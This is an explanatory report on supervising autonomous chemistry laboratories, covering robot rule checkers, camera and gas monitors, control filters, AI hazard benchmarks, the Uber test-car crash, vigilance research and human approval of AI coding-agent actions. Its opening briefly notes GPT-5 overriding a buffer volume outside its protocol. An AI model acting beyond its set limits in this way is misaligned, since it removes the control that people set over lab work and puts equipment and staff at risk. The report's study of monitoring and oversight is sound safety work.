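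Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded a company that makes laboratory AI, thinks fully self-driving laboratories are a bad idea. He told the trade magazine GEN that people should set the goals and limits, and that an AI's instructions should include the sentence "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This rule is sensible, but it relies on the AI to recognise when it has left the protocol. When GPT-5 overrode the buffer volume, a program that compared the volume with a fixed value would have been more dependable than such an instruction.

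Cong also considers the risk of physical harm from AI fairly low, because a person still has to carry out important steps, such as manufacturing a product. That was partly true at Ginkgo, where people prepared and loaded everything. But they did this before the robots combined the ingredients, so a person who loaded a bottle correctly would not necessarily know what the software would mix it with.

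## Tests of automatic safety checks in robotic laboratories

Ginkgo's staff discovered what their checks had missed after the robots had already run two faulty plates. Other researchers have looked for such gaps deliberately by staging faults and counting how many the software catches. Most of their tests cover the robots' movements and the state of the room, with far fewer covering what the chemicals might do.

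### RABIT, a rule checker for robot commands

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia uses robot arms to automate organic chemistry. Researchers control the equipment with short Python programs, so even students who know little about hardware can automate an experiment. Mistakes in these programs can damage the equipment. For example, software opens and closes the glass door of an instrument that weighs out powders, and the door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it.

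The laboratory already had some protection. A hotplate, for example, can have its own temperature limit, but that limit works independently of the other devices. Researchers also wrote checks into their programs, such as a maximum dose of 10 milligrams, but these were scattered through the code and easy to leave out.

In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe a program that checks every command before it reaches a device. They drew its rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's existing programs and its researchers. The recordings showed patterns, such as a door always opening before an arm went in. If a pattern conflicted with what the researchers considered safe, the team followed the researchers. That was sensible, because recordings show what people usually do, which may not be safe. Similar recordings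 of Hurley's work at UCLA would have made undersized syringes look normal.

RABIT has 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab. Certain conditions must hold before each action; for example, the door must be open before an arm can enter. If a condition fails, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. After each command, it also compares the devices' actual state with the expected state. Wattoo and colleagues point out that stopping can be dangerous, for instance if an arm is left holding a volatile chemical where someone could bump into it.

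The researchers first broke each rule deliberately, and RABIT caught every violation. This showed that the rules worked as written, but not that they covered the mistakes people make. A colleague acting as a naive programmer then introduced 16 bugs by adding, deleting or changing a few lines of code. The team used cheap robot arms and mock-ups, some made of cardboard, to avoid wrecking real equipment.

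RABIT initially caught eight of the 16. Its failures included:

- Two arms collided. They came from different manufacturers and used different coordinate systems, and converting between the systems gave an average error of 3 centimetres.
- An arm carried on without a vial, because no sensor could tell whether its gripper was holding one.
- A vial hit the platform and broke, because RABIT had not allowed for the extra length of an arm that is holding something.
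- An arm silently ignored an instruction to go somewhere it could not reach. If that stop was there to steer it round an obstacle, the next move could cause a collision.

The team fixed some of these problems, partly by letting only one arm move at a time, and RABIT then caught 12 of the bugs. Adding a simulator that checked an arm's whole path raised the total to 13. Even without the simulator, the improved version caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment. It did worst on bugs that only wasted chemicals, catching one of three.

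The later scores probably overstate how well RABIT works, because the team improved it after seeing the 16 bugs and then tested it on the same ones. The original 50% is a better guide to how it would handle new mistakes, although 16 bugs from one person are too few for a reliable estimate. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their detection rate as the chance of catching a bug in everyday use.

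RABIT never raised a false alarm in these tests. False alarms matter because people learn to ignore a system that keeps interrupting them. At the Berlinguette Lab, another robotic laboratory at the same university, staff had stopped using their safety sensors because the sensors might malfunction or raise frequent false alarms.

Setting up the checker creates new opportunities for error. One Hein Lab researcher took about three hours to describe the equipment for RABIT, and finding the mistakes took another four. One mistake was a minus sign instead of a plus, which put an object in the wrong place.

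RABIT does not detect people, and none of its 15 rules depends on which chemicals a container holds. It could stop a robot from knocking over a bottle, but not from pouring the bottle's contents into something that reacts violently with them.

### Chemist Eye: cameras that watch the room

A laboratory at the University of Liverpool has three mobile robots that work in the same room as people. The lithium batteries in these robots could make a fire worse, and an ordinary fire alarm does not signal the robots to move away.

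*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of camera stations connected to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model checks whether people are wearing lab coats and whether anyone appears to have collapsed. Infrared cameras measure the temperature of chosen places, such as a hotplate. If someone isn't wearing a coat, the system stops the robots and plays a spoken warning. After ten minutes it sends a message to staff. If it detects a possible injury or fire, it alerts staff immediately and uses the model to decide where the robots should go.

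The researchers tested the system on recordings from the laboratory to avoid putting anyone in danger. They sorted 2,000 images by hand, by whether the person wore a coat, and had volunteers kneel or crawl to imitate an accident. The results depended heavily on how they phrased the question. The better of two models was right about coats 74% of the time when asked a single yes-or-no question, and 97.5% of the time when the software asked three questions and searched the answers for words such as "coat". Three questions also worked best for spotting accidents, with 97% accuracy. Accuracy was only 50% with one long question listing six postures, which the model usually failed to answer with a yes or no.

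Choosing the best of several phrasings tends to overstate performance on new images. The journal version of *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower overall figure of 88% for spotting hazards.

The 2025 results do not separate missed accidents from false alarms, which have very different consequences. The best accident check took 6.7 seconds, so a camera could check one person about 4,300 times in an eight-hour day. If about 3% of those checks were wrong when the person was well, the camera would raise nearly 130 false alarms. Waiting for several positive results in a row would prevent many of them, but would also delay the response to a real accident.

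The researchers also tested whether the models could move the robots away from a simulated fire. The two models succeeded in 28 of 80 trials when given only a map, or a map and a list of every available position. In some failures they moved a robot close to the fire. They succeeded in 36 of 40 trials when conventional software had first removed the unsafe positions from the list. The paper's headline figure of 95% for decision-making relies on this shortened list.

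Most of the result therefore came from the conventional software. A fixed rule that sends each robot to its own safe parking place might work equally well, and Munguia-Galeano and colleagues suggest something similar. They conclude these models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions, but show promise for alerting people.

The fire detector triggers when the temperature passes a threshold, which the team set at 55 °C for the tests. Many normal reactions run hotter than that, so each location would need its own threshold. The tests did not measure how many real fires the cameras would miss.

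Chemist Eye could check for missing lab coats every day, which is part of an inspector's job. Like the inspection at UCLA, it would not detect an undersized syringe.

### PREVENT: looking before the robot acts

In *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), several of the same Liverpool researchers also gave a robot its own cameras and gas sensors. The robot checks the 70 centimetres of floor ahead while it drives, and inspects a rack or tray before handling it. If one image model flags the scene as abnormal, a second model tries to identify the problem. If the problem seems unsafe, the robot sends a photograph to a chemist and waits for permission to continue.

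The team staged hazards such as spilled solvent, dirty gloves, broken glass and uncapped vials. They tested each check on its own in three tasks:

| Accuracy of each check alone | Driving | Picking up a rack | Putting down a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image model (normal or abnormal) | 96.7% | 96% | 92% |
| Second image model, without extra training | 63% | 40% | 48% |
| Second image model, trained on these tasks | 90.4% | 90.2% | 98% |
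| Gas sensor | 88% | 90% | 90% |

The first image model mostly failed on small transparent objects and on an uncapped vial in the slot farthest from the camera. The team set the gas sensor's threshold at 2.5 parts per million, based on readings near sealed vials of three solvents, but readings from exposed isopropanol often fell below that.

Combining checks can help, but the effect depends on how they are combined. Suppose two independent checks each miss 4% of hazards and raise false alarms in 4% of safe scenes. If either check can stop the robot, together they miss only 0.16% of hazards but raise false alarms in 7.8% of safe scenes. If the robot stops only when both detect a hazard, they miss 7.8% of hazards but raise false alarms in only 0.16% of safe scenes.

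PREVENT combines both arrangements. While the robot is driving, either the first image model or the gas sensor can stop it, and the second image model then determines whether to alert a person. Before the robot handles anything, a low gas reading and a normal result from the first image model are enough for it to proceed. The second model does not check the scene in that case, so it cannot catch a hazard that the first one missed.

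In 54 preliminary runs, single checks tended to miss hazards and pairs of checks tended to raise false alarms. The team then tested the full system, PREVENT, in 30 runs with hazards and 30 without, and recorded no misses or false alarms. Without PREVENT, the robot failed in all 30 runs that included a hazard.

Missing none of the 30 staged hazards is a good result for three specific tasks, but the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The hazards also resembled those in the 5,003 images the team had collected to train and check the models. Veeramani and colleagues say the models would need further training for other tasks. The checks added 8% to the time the robot took to drive, 15% to the time it took to pick up a rack and 57% to the time it took to put one down.

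### Safe-SDL: writing operating limits as constraints

Chemist Eye and PREVENT monitor for hazards that a camera or gas sensor can detect. *Safe-SDL* (2026) addresses an earlier stage, when an AI can write a command that a machine accepts but that is dangerous to carry out. It proposes writing operating limits as mathematical constraints, enforced by software between the AI and the equipment.

The symbol x stands for everything the software tracks about the laboratory, such as temperatures, pressures, the positions of robots and the chemicals in stock. Each limit is a function c(x) that must satisfy

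c(x) ≤ 0

If a vessel must stay at or below 80 °C, the constraint function is c(x) = T − 80, where T is the vessel's temperature in °C. Positive values violate the limit, so 70 °C is allowed (c = −10) and 85 °C is not (c = 5). The laboratory must satisfy every constraint at once.

Waiting until the vessel reaches 80 °C could be too late, because it may already be heating too fast to stop. *Safe-SDL* therefore uses a control barrier function, a measure of the remaining safety margin that limits how quickly the margin can shrink. Here the margin is h = 80 − T, and the rule is

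rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. A filter then compares the AI's command, u_AI, with the commands that obey the rule, and sends the one closest to it. In mathematical terms, it minimises (u − u_AI)². A safe command passes through unchanged.

In a simple case, the command u sets how fast the vessel warms, in degrees per minute, and nothing else affects its temperature. With γ = 0.2 per minute, the rule becomes

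u ≤ 0.2 × (80 − T)

Suppose the AI always asks for 5 °C per minute:

| Vessel temperature | Fastest heating allowed | Command the filter sends |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 8 °C per minute | 5 °C per minute |
| 70 °C | 2 °C per minute | 2 °C per minute |
| 79 °C | 0.2 °C per minute | 0.2 °C per minute |
| 80 °C | 0 | 0 |

The vessel approaches 80 °C more and more slowly and never passes it.

Suppose the chemicals also react and warm the vessel by 3 °C per minute. If the filter's designer knows this, the rule becomes u ≤ 0.2 × (80 − T) − 3. At 70 °C the filter can allow at most −1, so it has to cool the vessel. If the designer doesn't know about the reaction, the filter still sends 2, and the vessel warms at 5 °C per minute. At 80 °C the filter turns the heating off, but the reaction keeps warming the vessel.

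The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on an accurate model of the process, accurate measurements, and controls strong enough to keep the process within its limits. The owners of T2 did not know about the second reaction, so they could not have included it in a model. Once T2's cooling had failed, a filter's command for more cooling would have had no effect.

The guarantee also covers only hazards that the designer has specified, so it does not help if the designer limits the wrong quantity. In Hawaii, a filter that enforced the tank's 140 psi pressure rating would have approved all eleven fills with an explosive gas mixture.

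*Safe-SDL* also proposes simulating each operation before running it. In its main chemical example, an AI proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will jump to 300 °C, so the software blocks the step. The AI then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software allows it. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but illustrates it with a schematic timeline and gives no measurements from the run. The example explains how the system is meant to work, but it is weak evidence that the system works in practice.

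The case for automatic control is strongest when a person could not react in time. *Safe-SDL* mentions a synthesis method that heats materials above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such work, it also recommends limiting the total energy available, which protects people even if the software fails.

Google has used automatic safety checks on real robots with VERID, a digital copy of a laboratory described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*. In one test, an AI tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long. The AI then switched to seven tips.

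Other errors got through because the simulation did not model them. In one experiment, each step was supposed to carry half of a dye into the next well but carried nearly 70%, because concentrated dye had settled at the bottom, where the tips were drawing it up. In another, a film of dye inside the tips added about 41% to the intended amount. The AI found the cause of the second error by changing which tip stayed dry and showing that the discrepancy moved with it, but by then the robots had run the flawed procedure.

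Both errors were harmless because the experiments used only dye and water. For the same reason, the experiments could not test VERID's rules against combining incompatible chemicals.

### Can AI models recognise the hazards nobody wrote down?

An AI model that reviewed each plan or watched each experiment might notice a hazard that the rules leave out. Several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give some idea of how well models could do this. LabSafety Bench tests how well models identify hazards, assess risks and predict consequences. *Safe-SDL* cites the benchmark's results as evidence that models often miss dangerous situations and should not supervise themselves.

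Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, made the test more realistic by using photographs from a robot's cameras. They prepared 164 tasks at a workbench, fume hood and sink, some of which the robot should refuse to do. They tested 33 models and also scored people with relevant training:

| | Multiple-choice score | Overall safety score | Moderate and high risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
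| People | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of any model, at 53.7%. That score averages several measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches the one human annotators wrote, so it does not mean that GPT-5.2 acted unsafely almost half the time. The last column, which is easier to interpret, shows that Gemini 3 Pro underestimated the risk about four times as often as people did.

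Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the same multiple-choice score, but their safety scores differed by almost ten points, so a laboratory that compared them only by a written quiz would miss this difference. Both models also tended to overlook transparent glassware. PREVENT's camera has the same weakness, so combining PREVENT with either model would help less than their separate scores suggest.

Newer models have replaced those in the LABSHIELD table. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) provides more recent results, based on 756 open-ended questions about images or instrument readings from real laboratory work, such as what has gone wrong or what to do next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41.9%.

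On a subset of 100 questions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five people at PhD level averaged 45.9%. Claude scored 43.7%, close to the trained chemists. Both scored below 50%, so the result does not justify letting either work unchecked. The models' most common mistakes were misreading the evidence and recommending something that contradicted it. Most of the questions concern ordinary laboratory judgement, so a high score would not prove that a model can recognise danger.

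Li and colleagues used two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to mark the answers, including those the two models had given themselves. Human experts also marked a sample of Claude's answers, and their average marks differed from the automatic ones by less than 1.5 percentage points in every category. This suggests that the automatic marks for Claude were accurate on average, but it does not test whether the two models marked their own answers too generously.

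Choosing the right action and carrying it out are also separate skills. *Labference* (2026), a technical report from November, tests simulated robots on a weighing task. A sample is already on the scale, and the robot must add the one weight that brings the total to a target. Two models trained to control robots chose the correct weight in only 20% and 18% of their trials, and completed the task in 16% and 8%. When one needed to add 10 grams, it successfully picked up and placed the 100-gram weight. Motion checks like most of RABIT's would not have caught this error, but using the wrong amount in a reaction could be serious, as it was at Texas Tech.

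A system controlled by a GPT model chose correctly in all ten of its trials and completed eight. Each trial took about 30 minutes of computing and about 50 seconds of movement. The simulator can pause while the model computes, but a real reaction continues. At T2, the explosion came only ten minutes after the telephone call to the owners. A model this slow could review a plan the day before an experiment, but it could not respond in time to a runaway reaction.

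### The public record of faults and accidents

Staged tests cannot show how often things go wrong in normal use. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns that accidents in these laboratories could range from near misses to catastrophic failures. There are few public accounts of actual incidents, and many appear in papers on other subjects.

A footnote about programming errors mentions broken doors at the Hein Lab. A researcher there also described crashing a robot arm into nearby equipment. The A-Lab's counts of failed tasks are more useful because they include the number of attempts.

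*Safe-SDL* lists more worrying types of incident, including reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, and incompatible mixtures caused by misidentified materials. It gives no dates, places or numbers, so readers cannot tell how serious the incidents were or whether anyone was nearly hurt.

It describes in more detail another incident, in which an AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with an unexpected one of the same mass. The instrument could not distinguish them, so the system treated the step as a success and continued, producing a complex mixture. The experiment failed but caused no injury. It shows that software can follow its rules correctly and still be wrong about what is in the flask. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

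None of these accounts describes an injury, but they are far too few to show that autonomous laboratories are safe. UCLA's injury rate is 0.7 a year for every 100 researchers. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous laboratory's rate is no higher, a team of ten would need to work there for 43 years, or about 430 person-years, without a recordable injury.

Laboratories could collect enough experience much faster by pooling their records. *Safe-SDL* recommends sharing anonymised reports of incidents and near misses, and measuring both false alarms and incidents per hour of operation. Forty-three teams of ten could collect enough experience in a year if they all counted injuries the same way and reported every one.

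## Uber's test car, 2018: a person employed to watch an automated system

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber was testing the car and employed a 44-year-old operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software made a mistake. The operator's phone was streaming a television show at the time.

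In the three university accidents, the people hurt were handling the hazard themselves. The operator in Tempe had little to do unless something went wrong, much like a person watching an autonomous laboratory.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB had better evidence than the laboratory investigators, because the car recorded what its sensors detected and a camera recorded where the operator was looking.

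### The last six seconds

Uber had added its own driving software to a Volvo XC90, along with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelled at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian about 350 feet away and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
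| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking | Kept looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to hold back | Looked up |
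| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently | Watched the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control, at 39 mph | Turned the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet the company trained its operators with dummies that did this, and operators said they routinely met such pedestrians on the road.

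Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had programmed the software to wait one second after it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun.

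After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even if braking hard could make the impact less severe.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a real car and a dummy gave similar results.

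After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system's commands should take priority. Before the crash, it had switched off an automatic protection and relied instead on a person's attention, which ranks much lower in the hierarchy of controls.

### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet for logging and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the logging, but the remaining operator now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. A second person could also have helped watch the road, and would probably have objected to the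 operator watching a television show.

Uber banned phone use and had a camera facing the operator in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Nobody can calculate from such checks how common phone use was, but the Tempe operator was clearly not the only one breaking the rule.

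The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the operator's recordings before the crash. She had never been disciplined, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The recording from her final trip shows what a supervisor might have seen. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

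### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle testing.

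This finding puts the operator first, although the same investigators concluded from the research that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Blaming someone for failing at a job explains little if almost nobody can do it reliably, but this operator was not trying to watch, since the show had started playing before the car reached the public road. A more conscientious operator would probably have prevented this crash, but Uber's plan depended on all 254 of its operators in Tempe staying alert on every trip.

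### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes an experiment in which a pointer moved around a blank dial, one step per second. About once every two minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Some watched for two hours without stopping, and others watched for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. People missed more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover while they kept watching, but the break restored their performance completely.

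The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the decline in detection at about 10% after 30 minutes, followed by a slower fall. Even fresh watchers missed many signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, reproduces results from three laboratories in which participants detected roughly 67% to 85% of the signals at the start and between just over 50% and about 75% at the end.

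Participants did better when they were given feedback on their performance. A telephone call encouraging them to try harder also helped, though the interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. Warning them that an aircraft was entering a danger zone did not help.

Psychologists still disagree about why watchers come to report fewer signals. They may become worse at distinguishing signals from everything else, or more reluctant to report one when they are unsure. False alarms help to distinguish the two, since a reluctant watcher reports fewer false signals as well as fewer real ones, but so does someone who has stopped looking. The remedy depends on the cause. A laboratory could encourage a reluctant watcher to report more by not penalising false alarms, but this would not help someone who is looking at a phone.

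Mackworth's results do not explain the Tempe crash very well. The operator looked away for the longest time only about 15 minutes after she reached the public road, before the performance of Mackworth's participants had usually finished declining. The experiment is more useful for judging what Uber could have expected from an operator who followed the rules.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

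Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the human part of a job harder. She was writing mainly about process plants, which are closer to autonomous laboratories than cars are.

Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, including watching the system and taking over when it fails.

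She cited Mackworth's work to argue that people cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so a plant needs automatic alarms. But then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Asking operators to keep a log does not guarantee they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade when people don't use them and an operator who has only been watching has a poor grasp of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation, and is likely to need more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

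A good control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might open a cooling valve a little further each day as a pipe slowly blocks. The temperature would look normal until the valve could open no further.

Bainbridge's last problem applies most directly to AI. She called it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that makes decisions because it can consider more information than a person, and do so faster. The person cannot check each decision as it happens, and can at most judge whether the result seems acceptable.

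She based her argument on earlier studies, not a new experiment, and did not conclude that plants should do without operators. She recommended practice on simulators and, where possible, some hands-on control in every shift. She also wanted computers to make decisions in a way operators could follow, even if this was less efficient.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on two related problems. Complacency means checking an automated system too little. Automation bias means relying too much on its advice, either by following a wrong recommendation or by missing a problem it did not flag. A chemist who approves a recipe with the wrong units because the software marked it "valid" shows automation bias.

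They found that complacency appears when people have other tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. In Tempe, Uber had given the operator a second task, logging events, and she had added another herself.

People also tend to be more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Checking a reliable system less often is partly sensible, so it is complacency only if someone checks less than the risk justifies.

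Better automation can still be safer overall, even if the person watching it becomes less attentive. Suppose a system fails ten times in 1,000 runs and its watcher catches 80% of the failures, leaving two uncaught. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails only once in 1,000 runs, but the watcher relaxes and catches only 40% of failures. That leaves an average of 0.6 uncaught failures per 1,000 runs, about a third as many as before, although the system itself fails a tenth as often.

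### How people supervise AI agents

Software developers now provide much more data on this subject. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, used to require users' approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of requests earlier in 2026. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

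If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. A better test is to include dangerous commands and count how many the reviewers stop. The software vendor Hyrax reports that Anthropic ran such a test, and that its testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline.

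Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it run longer, so it has an interest in this result. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and the decline within a session resembles the one Mackworth found.

Experience changes how people supervise. In a study of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code act without approving each action themselves in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does in response to one message), compared with 5% for beginners, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki.

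One explanation, given in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, is that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong. Another is that someone who approves every action can reject a bad one without interrupting. Some of the change may also come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences, as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reposting of the study, points out. People who dislike working with an agent probably also give up long before their 750th session. The figures do not show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

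### Are people better at responding to alarms?

People may supervise much better if a system alerts them only when they need to act. The Tempe trip offers a small piece of evidence. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because its software was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, even though she spent a third of the trip looking down.

Experiments support this too. The National Academies reports that people detect sounds more reliably than visual signals and that their detection of sounds declines less over time. Stronger and longer signals also help, and combining sight and sound works better than using either alone. In one experiment, researchers made the signals louder halfway through a session, and people detected more of them for the rest of the session.

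Claude Code's users also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans it proposes for a task but only 3% of its individual requests. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a user may reject a plan as clumsy or unnecessary without noticing any danger in it.

An alarm still has to sound early enough for the operator to respond. In Volvo's simulations, its collision warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact. If the operator had again taken three seconds to respond, she would have been too late, and Volvo's automatic braking would have had to prevent the crash, though she might have reacted faster to a collision warning. Uber's own alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

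Alarms also work only for problems that someone anticipated, and people may handle them badly when they are very rare. Training can help with this, because people who first practise with frequent signals do better later, even after signals become rare. A laboratory could therefore stage faults during training. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

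After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited each to four hours in the driver's seat. A new camera system sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The operator still had to watch continuously, but Uber no longer relied on that person to notice their own inattention.

### How a laboratory differs from a car

People in a laboratory often have more time to respond than Uber's operator had. Uber's software recognised the emergency in Tempe 1.2 seconds before impact, whereas T2's workers had ten minutes after the telephone call, and some heated reactions take hours to become dangerous. Bainbridge considered it reasonable to rely on a person to shut down a process if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response,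 she said, and if nobody can provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The same laboratory may contain a slowly warming flask, which gives a person all night to respond, and a tank of hydrogen and oxygen, where a spark leaves no time.

Early warning is easier in a laboratory than in a car. A temperature alarm can sound many degrees below the dangerous point, but a car passes pedestrians at close range all day, so an alarm for each one would mean constant false alarms. A temperature alarm would not, however, detect that a robot had picked up the wrong bottle.

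The number of runs each person supervises depends on how the laboratory organises its work. If Ginkgo's six remote monitors had split the main experiment's 480 plates equally, each would have had 80, close to the Tempe operator's 73 laps. But a lap took well under an hour, while a plate usually incubated for 20 hours. Watching one plate continuously would take as long as 40 of Mackworth's half-hour sessions, so the monitors would have to rely on alarms or occasional checks.

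A driver also knows what a dangerous situation looks like. Anyone watching the road in Tempe would have known to brake for a woman with a bicycle. The engineer at T2, by contrast, was paying full attention but expected a fire, not an explosion.

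## Which supervision failures carry over to autonomous experiments

UCLA, Texas Tech, the University of Hawaii and T2 Laboratories worked with different chemicals under different rules, but supervision failed in similar ways.

| | UCLA | Texas Tech | Hawaii | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | None written for syringes | 100 mg, passed on by word of mouth | On pressure, not on oxygen | None based on the second reaction |
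| Asking for help | Left to Sangji | Left to the students | Ekins-Coward asked, with no recorded answer | Operator telephoned the owners |
| Unreviewed changes | Three times the scale | A hundred times the spoken limit | New tank, new gauge, more oxygen | New recipes, then bigger batches |
| Earlier warnings | Plungers pulled out of syringes | 30 g of explosive made by mistake | Electric shocks, a small explosion | Three overheated batches |
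| What inspectors looked at | Lab coats, solvent storage | General conditions | Storage of gas cylinders | Readiness for a sodium accident |
| Power to stop work | Safety office said it had none | Safety office saw itself as a consultant | No outsider reviewed the tank | Owners had it |
| Supervisor's knowledge | Harran thought the scale appropriate | PIs knew the danger, not the amount | Yu knew the gases were hazardous | Owners did not know the danger |

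*A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* (Fukuoka and Furusho, 2022) analysed explosion reports from two universities and concluded that other universities could learn from the factors behind them. An autonomous laboratory differs from a university group more than two universities differ from each other, so each pattern of failure needs to be checked separately. A pattern should not carry over if its cause disappears when software chooses the experiments.

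Evidence that a supervision failure carries over is direct if someone has seen that failure in an autonomous laboratory. Evidence from ordinary laboratories, or from AI systems doing other work, applies by analogy. On some questions there is no evidence.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Texas Tech's limit stayed unwritten because people can work together for years on spoken instructions, but a program can enforce a limit only if someone has entered it. In Toronto, the researcher had to approve written limits before the agent could use the instrument. An autonomous laboratory can therefore avoid relying on spoken limits.

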